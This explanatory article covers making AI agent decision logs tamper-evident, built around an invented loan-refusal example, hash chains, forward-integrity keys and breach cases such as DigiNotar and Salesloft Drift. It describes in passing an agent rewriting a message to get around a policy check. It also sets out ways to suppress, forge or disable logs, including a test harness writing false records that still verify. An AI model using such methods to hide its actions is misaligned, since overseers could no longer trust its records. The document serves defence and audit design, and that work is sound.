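# Keeping AI decision records trustworthy during a security breach

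## What an AI decision record contains and who relies on it

An AI decision record is a stored account of one decision by an AI system: the inputs, the model and policy versions in force, the output, any human approval, the action and its effect. A log is an ordered series of these records, called entries. AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that act by calling other software. They can approve credit, run commands and move money. When one of these actions goes wrong, investigators, courts and the people affected use the log to find out what happened.

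During a security breach, an intruder who takes over the machine that makes the decisions can often reach the records on it. Security engineers faced this problem long before AI. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, draws on a principle from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. An AI agent's log holds judgements about people as well as logins and file accesses, and somebody may have to defend those judgements a year later.

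### One refused application

In an invented example, a lender's AI agent decides one loan application per second. It starts at 09:00:00, so each entry's number equals the seconds elapsed since then. At 13:20:00 it reaches application 15,600, a request for €12,000 over five years.

The agent fetches the applicant's file from a credit bureau. The file lists €860 a month in existing repayments against an income of €2,500. The new loan would add €240, bringing repayments to €1,100, or 44% of income. The agent proposes a refusal. A policy check, a set of fixed rules outside the model, compares the proposal with version 12 of the lending policy. That version caps repayments at 40% of income and lets the agent refuse loans under €25,000 without a person's approval, so the proposal passes. The agent calls the letter service, which sends the letter. The loan database then changes the application from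 "open" to "refused", and the recording software appends entry 15,600 to the log.

Forty minutes later, at 14:00:00, an intruder takes over the server that runs both the agent and the log. Three weeks after that, the applicant complains that the bureau's file belonged to someone else with the same name.

### The fields and the questions they settle

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every action an agent takes. The fields for the refusal are as follows.

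| Field | Content of entry 15,600 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refuse; send the standard refusal letter | What did the model propose? |
| Policy check | Policy version 12; 44% against a cap of 40%; passed | Did the proposal comply with the rules in force? |
| Human approval | None; not required under €25,000 | Did a person authorise it, and who? |
| What ran | The exact calls to the letter service and the loan database | What did the system do? |
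| Effects | Letter accepted for delivery; status now "refused" | What changed as a result? |
| Sources consulted | Fingerprints of the application form and the bureau file | What information did the decision rest on? |
| Software versions | Releases of the model, the agent and each tool | Which software decided? |
| Delegation | Task from the lender's intake system; authority limited to loans under €25,000 | Who asked for this, and with what authority? |

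The outcome of the applicant's complaint depends on the sixth row. Without it, the lender could show that 44% exceeds 40% but not whose figure the 44% was.

One reason to store the proposal, the execution and the effect separately is that a logged decision does not prove the action took place. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that logs each decision on an agent's action before releasing the answer, and deliberately crashed, froze and cut off its components. Of 155,946 requests, 287 left a decision in the log although the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor who assumed that every recorded decision led to an action would have counted thousands of actions that may never have taken place.

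Approval is the field that firms can most easily fill with evidence weaker than it looks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a matching permission. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface logged a click. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the approval field to include a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

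*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many entries the log holds. For example, if the lender must have a person approve every refusal of €25,000 or more but its log has no approval field, nobody can tell from the log whether it followed that rule. Zhao finds a gap of this kind in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. An entry for the refusal could then show that a letter was sent but not who it was sent to.

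*Brain API* (2026) reports that an auditor could answer all six questions from a full decision record, but only two from a plain log of proposals and verdicts. The plain log didn't include the options the system had passed over, or enough information to reconstruct the decision. The questions come from the same source as the full record format, so the score probably overstates how well the full record performs. Separate fields also make records easier to search. In a synthetic incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for one policy check and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A lookup by field returned only the correct match.

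Some fields in a decision record refer to other records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's reviewers need the model version, the prompt templates and settings in use at the time, and the name of whoever approved the rollout. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. There is also no agreed format for gathering it. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares eight logging formats and finds that each addresses one specific concern, such as data lineage or clinical compliance.

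### Traces, explanations and stated reasoning

Engineers already collect a great deal of data about agents, but not all of it can serve as evidence. A debugging trace lists the steps of a run so that a developer can find a fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that tracing tools are designed for a log that the operator can change and that a single party both writes and reads. Such a log is useless in a dispute with the operator, though it works well enough for fixing bugs. Traces also tend to leave out the troublesome parts of a run, such as blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or had been rewritten to get around a rule.

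An explanation of a model's output also differs from a record of the decision. The lender's data scientists could rerun the credit model next month and calculate which inputs pushed the result towards refusal. That would describe how the model behaves, perhaps in a newer version, but it would not establish the grounds on which the lender refused the loan at 13:20. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes this distinction from administrative law. American courts review an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not supply new ones. The rule does not bind a private lender, and Brandes uses it only as a guide to design. The reason for the rule still applies, because even if a record written later is accurate, a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

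Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately exclude from the record the reasoning text that many language models produce before answering. This text varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Models' accounts of their own decisions can also be unreliable. But if an instruction hidden in a document steered the agent, the excluded text might have contained the first sign of it. The list of sources partly compensates for this because it at least identifies the document.

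### Four readers

The lender needs the most detail. It has to find out how many of the day's other refusals rested on mismatched bureau files and correct them, so its staff must be able to search every field of every entry.

The applicant needs one entry, which identifies the bureau file in words she can follow. She wins her case with that entry, and software fingerprints are of little use to her. Brandes lists four things a reader should be able to do with a decision record: explain the outcome, see the limits of what it means, derive it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

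An insurer asked to pay for the breach wants to know when the intruder took control, which payments went out afterwards, and whether the lender really ran the controls it described when it bought the policy. It cares less about why any one applicant was refused.

A regulator usually tests statements about many decisions, such as the claim that a person approved every refusal of €25,000 or more. Zhao shows that one authenticated exception refutes such a statement, provided the approval records are complete, while confirming it requires evidence that the log includes every decision in scope. Missing entries therefore matter far more to the regulator than to the applicant, who already has her refusal letter.

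These needs conflict, since neither the insurer nor the applicant should see other people's incomes. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry under its own key, so an operator can decrypt three entries out of a thousand for an auditor without revealing the rest. This protection assumes a cooperative audit. If a court compels the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, the court can read every entry in it.

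### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

*ClinGuard* (2026), a design for clinical AI, separates an entry's payload, which an auditor reads, from its envelope, which shows that the entry is authentic and in its proper place. The envelope consists of a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an entry of any length into 64 characters. Changing "refused" to "approved" in the entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who edits an entry can also replace the old hash with a new one.

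A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap by mixing a secret key into the fingerprint. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes the simplest protection for a log as a MAC on every entry, with a key unique to that entry so that nobody can shuffle the order. But anyone who checks a MAC needs the same key, and could use it to forge one. With a digital signature, the lender signs with a private key and anyone can verify with a public one, so an applicant's lawyer can check an entry without being able to fake it. Both tools depend on keeping the secret signing key from an intruder, which is why some designs change their keys over time.

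A hash chain ties entries together. Call entries 15,599 to 15,602 e1, e2, e3 and e4, so that the refusal is e2. Write H for the hash function and h0 for the hash that the log already holds for entry 15,598. Then:

- h1 = H(h0, e1)
- h2 = H(h1, e2)
- h3 = H(h2, e3)
- h4 = H(h3, e4)

If someone changes the refusal to an approval, e2 no longer matches h2. Replacing h2 breaks h3, and replacing h3 breaks h4, so the forger has to rewrite every later hash. An intruder who controls the server can do this easily. The forgery fails only if someone elsewhere kept a copy of the old h4, or if the hashes carry MACs or signatures that the intruder cannot produce. Shaw stresses that if the intruder just deletes e4, the remaining three links still verify.

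A Merkle tree arranges the same four entries in pairs:

- left = H(H(e1), H(e2))
- right = H(H(e3), H(e4))
- root = H(left, right)

The root commits the lender to all four entries. To prove to the applicant that her refusal is among them, the lender gives her e2, H(e1) and the value "right". She recomputes the root and compares it with a copy she trusts, without reading any part of anyone else's file. The proof grows slowly with the number of entries, and a proof for one of the 18,000 entries between nine and two o'clock takes 15 hashes.

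With these tools the lender can make its log tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected afterwards. A tamper-evident log is not necessarily tamper-resistant, which would mean that an intruder could not change it, or could do so only with great difficulty. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can stop an intruder from deleting entries. To prevent deletion, the operator needs to record entries on something that cannot be overwritten, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

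### The system writes its own record

These mechanisms protect what the recording software wrote. In most deployments, that software is part of the system whose conduct is in question. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found that in every one, the harness, the code that carries out the model's tool calls, was the only writer of the record. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified in all 28.

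Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft for an internet standard, conclude that an agent that records itself can produce useful data for its operator but cannot, on its own, give proof to a third party. Software that records accurately does not remove the problem, because people have interests in what a log contains. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, in which some respondents described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them. Until the letter service or the post office confirms that the letter in entry 15,600 went out, there is only the lender's word for it.

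### Before and after the compromise time

An intruder makes this worse from the compromise time, t_c, when they gain control of the system that writes the log. For the lender, t_c is 14:00:00, just after entry 18,000. An earlier break-in to another machine, such as a receptionist's laptop, does not count until it leads to control of the logging system.

The lender's software wrote entries 1 to 18,000 normally, before t_c. The intruder may later try to alter or delete them, and cryptography can expose the attempt if the lender prepared for it. From entry 18,001 on, the server writes whatever the intruder wants, so a well-formed, correctly signed entry from 14:05 may describe a loan that nobody applied for. Schneier and Kelsey concluded that no security measure can protect these later entries, and Bindschaedler and colleagues apply the same limit to AI agents.

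An entry from before t_c can still record a mistaken decision. Entry 15,600, for example, accurately describes how the agent refused a loan because of someone else's debts. Some entries also span t_c. If the agent decides at 13:59:59 and the letter service responds three seconds later, the decision is from before t_c and the recorded effect is from after it.

In the example, t_c is known, but in a real breach investigators have to estimate it, often from logs the intruder could access. A wrong estimate means some entries are wrongly classed as protected or unprotected. If the intruder had actually taken over the lender's server at 13:00, 3,600 entries that looked safe would be unprotected, including the applicant's refusal.

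## How intruders damage records: alteration, deletion, suppression and forgery

Once the intruder controls the lender's server, they can damage its log in four ways. These differ in whether the event took place and whether the recording software wrote a true entry for it at the time.

| Damage | Did the event happen? | Did the software write a true entry? | What is in the log now? |
|---|---|---|---|
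| Alteration | Yes | Yes | A changed entry |
| Deletion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Suppression | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Forgery | No | No | An invented entry |

Someone who has only the log cannot tell deletion from suppression, since both leave no entry, or alteration from forgery, since both leave a well-formed one. The difference matters for protection because a true entry exists before an intruder alters or deletes it, so the lender can copy it or publish its hash beforehand. With suppression and forgery, there is never a true entry to copy. Equivocation, showing different versions of a log to different readers, builds on these four methods and has a separate remedy, external anchoring.

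### The four kinds on the lender's log

Suppose the intruder wants the €12,000 from application 15,600. They alter the entry to show existing repayments of €610 instead of €860, which lowers the total to 34% of income, and they replace the refusal with an approval. This requires permission to overwrite stored entries, which comes with control of the server. The altered entry then contradicts records the intruder does not control. The letter service accepted a refusal letter at 13:20, the applicant has that letter, and the credit bureau's file still shows €860.

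Now suppose the intruder got in through application 17,940, which arrived at 13:59:00 with a malicious attachment. They delete its entry, which requires permission to remove stored data. The numbering then jumps from 17,939 to 17,941. To hide the jump, they have to alter the next 60 entries by renumbering them. Outside the server, the bureau has a record of the lender's query about that applicant, and the intake system may still have the application form.

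To suppress an entry, the intruder needs control of the recording software or its settings, but no access to stored entries. At 14:05:00 the agent approves the intruder's own request for €20,000 and pays it out, and the software writes nothing. The next decision, a second later, gets number 18,300, which the missing one would have had, so the numbering has no gap. In the example, an auditor could notice that every later entry is one second late for its number, but applications to a real lender arrive irregularly, so nobody would notice the delay. However, the bank's statement shows a payment of €20,000 with no matching decision in the records.

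To forge a record, an intruder must be able to append entries and, if the lender signs them, use its signing key. The server can do both, so an intruder who controls it can invent a loan and name an employee who approved it. The bureau will have no record of a query, the intake system will have no application, and the employee will not remember approving the loan. These gaps suggest forgery, but they are weaker evidence than a bank statement because other systems lose data too.

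The same damage can be both suppression and forgery. If the agent approves a loan at 14:05 but the server records a refusal, that is suppression because the approval was never recorded, and forgery because the refusal never happened. An intruder can also backdate a forged entry to before t_c. For example, they could insert an approval dated 13:30 into the part of the log that the uncompromised software wrote. This is one reason to prevent changes to the order of entries as well as their contents.

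### Quieter ways to the same result

An intruder can do much of this without editing the log. One way is to shorten the retention period, so that the lender's routine clean-up job deletes entries early, on schedule and with full authority. If the intruder cuts the period from five years to 14 days, entry 15,600 will be gone when the applicant complains three weeks later. The intruder needs administrator rights over the log's settings, and the change will appear in the history of those settings if the lender keeps one.

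How far back this reaches depends on the product. Microsoft says in a support note on Power Platform, its set of tools for building business software, that administrators can delete audit logs and set how long they are kept, but that entries older than a new retention policy stay until someone deletes them by hand. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* gives a default retention period of one year for customers who pay for its monitoring products, and they can adjust it.

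Another way is to change something that the entry refers to. Entry 15,600 contains two figures from version 12 of the lending policy, but not the policy's text. Suppose version 12 also requires the agent to match bureau files on date of birth as well as name. Someone who removes that rule from the stored text makes the refusal look as though it followed the policy, while the entry is unchanged and every hash in the chain still verifies. The agent's prompt can be changed in the same way, because the entry contains the agent's release number but not its instructions. This takes write access to wherever the lender keeps its policies and prompts, which is often open to more people than the log is. Old backups would show the change, and so would the entry if it contained a hash of the policy text and not just a version number.

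Flooding overwrites or buries real entries with a large volume of junk. An outsider who can only submit applications can add entries no faster than the agent makes decisions, which is one per second, although the fake applications would crowd out real customers. An intruder on the server can append entries much faster. If the log holds a million entries and then overwrites the oldest, 500 junk entries a second would wipe out everything from before 14:00 in about 33 minutes. If the log has no limit, the real entries survive, but investigators have to find them among the junk. A flood is hard to hide because it shows up in both the log's size and the network traffic. It therefore suits an intruder who wants to destroy evidence more than one who wants to stay unnoticed.

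Finally, the intruder can restore the whole machine to an earlier state. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, includes reverting a cloud server to an old snapshot to remove evidence. Restoring a snapshot from 13:00 would erase 3,600 of the lender's entries, including the applicant's refusal, and leave a log that was fully consistent as of 13:00. The intruder needs rights in the cloud provider's management console to do this, but no login on the server. The provider's own records are the obvious place to look for evidence of the restoration.

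### Switching the recording off

The simplest form of suppression is to turn recording off before doing anything else. With AI systems in the cloud, this can be a single administrative change. Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to run language models, can store every prompt and response. The security company Trend Micro notes that this invocation logging is off by default, so a customer who never turned it on has no such records. For customers who did, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents an operation that deletes the invocation logging.

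Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a published rule for detecting such changes, covers two cases. Deleting the logging setting stops new entries, and overwriting it can send them to storage that the intruder owns or the customer does not monitor. For the lender, both are suppression, but overwriting can also give the intruder the prompts, which contain applicants' incomes. An intruder can do either with the credentials of an administrator who has the right permission, without controlling the lender's server.

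The change leaves an entry in CloudTrail, a separate AWS service that logs administrative actions, and Elastic's rule searches CloudTrail for it every five minutes. This helps only if the stolen credentials do not also give access to CloudTrail. The entry on cloud logs in MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) describes intruders with sufficient permissions disabling CloudTrail before they go further.

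That entry also gives a real example from a different product, Microsoft 365, where the group APT29 turned off auditing for particular accounts before stealing their email. An intruder can also reduce auditing by moving a user to a cheaper licence, which looks like cost-cutting to anyone who finds it later. The MITRE ATT&CK page on the broader technique describes how the group Salt Typhoon disabled logging and stopped devices from sending their logs to central collectors. It also describes a tool used by the group APT5 that blocks only certain log events, which is harder to notice than a log that stops.

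MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports that the catalogue's April release split the old category Defense Evasion into Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment, for interfering with defences so that defenders "can't see or trust what's happening". In the current version, released in October 2026, most of the techniques aimed at logs are under one heading, "Disable or Modify Tools", with separate entries for disabling or modifying Windows, Linux and cloud logs and for clearing logs on Windows, Linux and Mac machines.

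Disabling corresponds to suppression and clearing to deletion. The general wording about modifying logs and manipulating the data that defenders rely on partly covers alteration. No technique listed under Defense Impairment specifically involves inserting invented entries. The closest is faking a security tool's display so that the tool appears to be working. A lender that planned its defences from this list would prepare well for missing entries but might overlook false ones.

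Not every tool uses the new labels yet. Elastic's rule for Bedrock still uses the heading "Impair Defenses", which no longer exists, although Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* advises customers to review anything that refers to it.

### DigiNotar: deletion and suppression on the same servers

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed files a browser uses to check that a website really belongs to, for example, Google. In July 2011 an intruder used its servers to issue certificates in the names of Google, Skype, the CIA and many others. No AI was involved, but the investigators published enough detail to sort the damage by type. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports that the intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates. Each server kept its own logs, and there was no separate log server.

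The software logged the intruder's signings in the ordinary way, and the investigators used those accurate entries to count 531 forged certificates. The same machines also held databases of issued certificates, from which the investigators could recover only 332 of the 531. They concluded that the intruder had deleted records from these databases.

One of the missing certificates was for Google, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. When it became public in late August, DigiNotar's staff searched their software for its serial number and found nothing. In *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report written within a week, Prins (2011) concluded that nobody knew how many certificates the intruder had issued without any record. According to the final report, investigators later found the Google certificate's serial number in a deleted file they recovered,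 so a record had existed and somebody had removed it. This report therefore classes the case as deletion, although it looked like suppression in September 2011.

The log recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number, which is required to revoke a certificate. Staff eventually created a new certificate with the same serial number as the forged one and revoked that. For another 198 forged certificates, the investigators had a log entry but no serial number.

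The DigiNotar breach also involved suppression. On the server that issued government certificates, the logging service was off for about eight hours on 2 July, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues presume that the intruder stopped it. On another server, logging stopped for about six and a half hours on the night after the first forged certificates, and nobody can say what happened during either gap.

The software signed blocks of log entries to reveal tampering, but checking the signatures gave misleading results in both directions. The logs from the government server passed, and Prins correctly wrote in the interim report that they had no traces of deleted entries. However, no entries had been recorded for eight hours. Two log files from another server failed the check, one of them probably because the defenders had shut the server down on 20 July when they saw it issuing forged certificates.

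Evidence from outside these logs exposed the intruder. On 19 July DigiNotar repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with its back-office records, and the test found certificates that had no matching record. The company revoked those it could find and believed the matter was closed. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning displayed by the Chrome browser, which makes an extra check on Google's certificates.

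A third source, DigiNotar's log of certificate validation requests, revealed the scale of the interception. A browser can send such a request to the issuer to check that a certificate is still valid. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 654,313 requests about the forged Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar's system returned "good" for every one, because the standard at the time prescribed that response for serial numbers the issuer had no record of. The log also contained requests about eight other serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

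The request log was also DigiNotar's own, so unlike the Gmail user's warning, it was not independent evidence. But the victims' browsers generated its entries weeks after the break-in, so an intruder who had removed traces from the certificate servers in July could not have removed those entries in advance. The count is rough because several users can share an address and some older browsers never sent such requests.

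Hoogstraaten and colleagues wrote that the intruder might also have replaced log files with earlier versions, but they documented no invented entries. The case therefore establishes deletion and suppression, leaves alteration open and offers no evidence of forgery. The distinction hardly mattered to DigiNotar, because nobody could confirm from the logs that any of the eight servers had stayed clean. Nobody could therefore rely on certificates from those servers, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September 2011.

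### Salesloft Drift: deleting one record of two

In August 2025 intruders attacked companies through Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft. Companies used Drift to talk to website visitors and connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift held tokens for this connection, which are credentials that let one program act inside another. The intruders stole the tokens and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media. The intruders wanted the chat agent's access, and the agent itself made no bad decision.

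The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the intrusion into its own account. The intruder spent several days exploring and counting records. On 17 August at 11:11:56, they started a bulk export of customers' support cases, which took just over three minutes. They deleted the export job at 11:15:42, 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare learned of this only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, and it then reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports that the intruders also deleted their query jobs across the wider campaign, and that the logs were unaffected.

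The intruder deleted the export job, which was the less important of two records. The intruder had created the job, and the account that creates such a job can evidently remove it. The platform kept the more important record, the event logs, separately from the jobs. Deleting the job added to the evidence, because Cloudflare's timeline includes the deletion, to the second, and the internet address it came from.

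Neither Cloudflare nor Larsen and colleagues explain why the intruders left the event logs alone, but Salesforce's documentation suggests a reason. Event log data are read-only, so users cannot alter an entry or remove a single row. They can delete whole log files, a feature meant for privacy requests, but a Salesforce help page shows that this is off by default. Salesforce's *Delete Event Monitoring Data* explains that an administrator must first enable deletion and give the user a special permission. A separate audit trail records both steps. A stolen chat-agent token would probably not have carried that permission. This explanation is an inference, and the intruders may never have tried to tamper with the logs.

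The surviving logs were not guaranteed to be complete either. Salesforce warns customers that its event logs "aren't a system of record for user activity" and can lose data when it moves a customer to other machines or has an outage. A separate setting controls whether the log files are generated, and Salesforce says it is off by default. An organisation that had never turned it on would have had much less evidence for reconstructing the theft.

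### Missing entries without a break-in

Suppression, as defined above, can happen without an intruder or even a motive. In 2025, for example, two Microsoft products failed to record events because of internal faults.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. When it does, the company's audit log should show which file it opened and for whom. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security training firm Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on this log and noticed that some file accesses were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that anyone with an ordinary account and access to Copilot could cause this. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file but not link to it, Copilot gave the summary and the audit log showed no access.

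Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed its fix on 17 August. It told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. *AI assistant*, from the German technology news site heise online, reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of another AI company, had described the fault at a security conference in August 2024. If it was the same fault throughout, audit logs were unreliable for at least a year.

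The behaviour and the fix are documented, but the cause is not. Since the link made the difference, the software may have logged a file only when it produced a link to it, but Microsoft has not confirmed this. Pistachio inferred that most Copilot customers' logs are probably wrong from how easily Korman ran into the fault by accident, and nobody has published a count of missing entries. Copilot opened a file and the log did not show it, which is suppression. Heise's headline calls this falsifying the logs, but neither Pistachio nor heise describes an entry with false contents. According to Pistachio the log was empty, while heise describes an empty entry, which would at least have shown an investigator that somebody had used Copilot at that moment.

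The other fault affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, and left some changes to those agents out of the audit log. The security company Datadog found the fault by changing a test agent's settings, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with Microsoft's list of events that it should contain. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that four kinds of change had left no entry: removing the requirement to log in, turning off the recording of conversations, sharing the agent with other users and publishing a new version.

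Together they are worse than any one alone. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to the public, turned off its conversation log, published the result and then questioned it anonymously about the company's data. Neither the changes nor the conversations would have appeared in a log. Knowles describes this as a possible attack and does not report that anyone carried it out.

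Microsoft reproduced the fault in September 2025 and fixed it in early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events now appeared. When Datadog repeated the test in November, the changes to the login requirement and to conversation recording were missing again. In January 2026, one of the two appeared some of the time. In March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog still found that the two events appeared inconsistently or not at all. The first fault is established because Microsoft also saw it, but the only evidence for the second is Datadog's tests. Nobody has identified the cause of either. The retests show that checking a log for completeness once is not enough, because the provider can change the software at any time.

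When somebody turns off the recording of prompts on Bedrock, another service logs the change. In Copilot Studio, the entry for turning off the recording of conversations was one of those missing before the fix. For that period, Knowles could suggest only indirect traces, such as sign-ins to Copilot Studio and the creation or deletion of agents. An investigator could use these to learn who had been using the tool, but not what they had changed.

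## Forward integrity: protecting entries written before the break-in

A plain hash chain does not protect the applicant's refusal from an intruder who can rewrite the later hashes. After changing entry 15,600, the intruder can recompute the 2,401 hashes from that entry through entry 18,000, and the chain will verify again.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that keeps a hash chain of AI-assisted decisions. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds. At that speed, the intruder could rebuild the chain in about a twentieth of a second. Nakrani tested the library by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting an event in 2,000 freshly built chains, and it detected every change. But these trials left the later hashes unchanged, and a competent intruder would replace them. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain,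 and leaves the remedy, keeping a copy of the latest hash outside that storage, to future work.

A MAC with a fixed key does not protect earlier entries, because the server needs that key for its next entry and the intruder will find it there. The key on the server at 14:00 must therefore be useless for forging MACs on anything written before 14:00.

### A key that changes with every entry

Bellare and Yee introduced the term "forward integrity" in a 1997 report and worked out the theory of such keys in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). Schneier and Kelsey published a complete logging scheme in 1998 and a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.

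In a simple version, the server picks a random key k0 before the first entry and sends a copy to a verifier, a machine or person the intruder cannot reach. It computes its first signing key, k1 = H(k0), and erases k0. For each entry e_i it then takes three steps:

1. It computes a tag that covers the entry and the tag before it: t_i = MAC(k_i, t_(i−1), e_i).
2. It computes the next key: k_(i+1) = H(k_i).
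3. It erases k_i.

The first entry has no tag before it, so t0 is a row of zeros. A hash function is practical to compute in only one direction, so anyone who has k5 can compute k6 but can't feasibly compute k4 from k5.

To keep the example short, suppose the lender's log begins with the four entries used earlier, 15,599 to 15,602, and the intruder breaks in just after the fourth.

| Entry | Tag stored | Key erased | Key left on the server |
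|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | t1 = MAC(k1, t0, e1) | k1 | k2 |
| e2, the refusal | t2 = MAC(k2, t1, e2) | k2 | k3 |
| e3 | t3 = MAC(k3, t2, e3) | k3 | k4 |
| e4 | t4 = MAC(k4, t3, e4) | k4 | k5 |
| e5, after the break-in | t5 = MAC(k5, t4, e5) | Up to the intruder | k5 and all later keys |

The intruder finds four entries, four tags and k5. To change the refusal in e2 to an approval, they need k2 to compute a new t2. But k5 is H(H(H(k2))), and they cannot run the hash function backwards. Keeping the old t2 doesn't work either, because the verifier computes k2 from k0 and gets a different tag for the altered entry. If the intruder deletes e2 and moves the later entries up, the verifier checks e3 with k2 instead of k3, and the check fails. It also fails if the intruder swaps two entries or inserts a backdated entry between two real ones.

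The intruder can still use k5 to give e5 a valid tag, so the protection ends at t_c, the boundary that Schneier and Kelsey stated. They add that e4 is also unprotected if the intruder takes over after the server has tagged e4 but before it has erased k4.

An intruder can also mislead investigators about when the break-in happened. Schneier and Kelsey describe an intruder who breaks in without leaving a trace and, hours later, writes log entries for a fake attack. If the lender's intruder faked a break-in at 16:00, investigators might take 16:00 as t_c and trust 7,200 entries that the intruder could have written.

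A cruder attack is to delete the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey make this detectable by having the server register each new log with the verifier, so the verifier has a record that the log should exist. The verifier can still detect the deletion only when the server next contacts it, or fails to do so when expected. An operator who expects frequent break-ins can have the server make contact more often. If the connection were fast and never failed, the operator would not need the scheme, because the server could send each entry away as it wrote it.

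Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry under a key derived from its signing key, so an intruder who arrives at 14:00 cannot read the incomes in the morning's entries. This protects only the copy in the lender's log, because the intruder now controls the agent and can use it to read the incomes in the loan database.

### Who else could forge an entry

As with any MAC, anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, and a verifier with k0 could forge the tag on every entry. If the lender's compliance department holds k0, the tags protect the lender against an intruder but do not protect the applicant against the lender.

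Schneier and Kelsey considered letting ordinary servers verify each other's logs, but found that an attacker who took over the verifying server could rewrite the other server's entire log. One of the two partial remedies they suggested is to keep several parallel logs, each with a different verifier.

The second is for the server to announce in advance how many entries the log will have. The verifier computes the signing key for the last entry and the keys for reading the others, then deletes k0. An attacker who later takes over the verifier can read and close the log but cannot alter the earlier entries. The verifier can still check the whole log with the last entry's signing key, because in Schneier and Kelsey's version each tag covers a running hash of everything before it.

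Digital signatures avoid this problem, and *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) applied them to forward integrity. In a simple version of such a scheme, the server regularly creates a new pair of keys, signs the new public key with the old private key, and erases the old private key. Anyone can then check the whole log starting from the first public key.

Signatures take more computation than MACs. That rules them out for logs that receive many thousands of messages a second, but a lender that makes one decision a second has ample time for them. A signature shows only that someone with the private key produced it, so a lender that secretly kept its old private keys could rewrite its own log, and only a root published before the dispute would expose the change.

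### Cutting off the end

Like a plain hash chain, the five-entry scheme doesn't detect truncation, the deletion of entries from the end of the log. If an intruder deletes e4 and its tag, the remaining entries still verify. On the lender's server, the intruder could delete entry 17,940, the application with the malicious attachment, and everything after it, then present the tag of entry 17,939 as the latest. The log would end at 13:58:59, as if the server had failed a minute before the break-in.

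The intruder cannot continue the shortened log, because the next entry would need a key that the server has already erased. Schneier and Kelsey therefore require a closing entry, so that a log without one is suspect. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, mentions another remedy, in which the auditor has the server sign a known message just before an audit. Both remedies depend on the server still running and the auditor insisting on the extra entry. A real crash also leaves a log without an ending, so an intruder can pretend that the server crashed.

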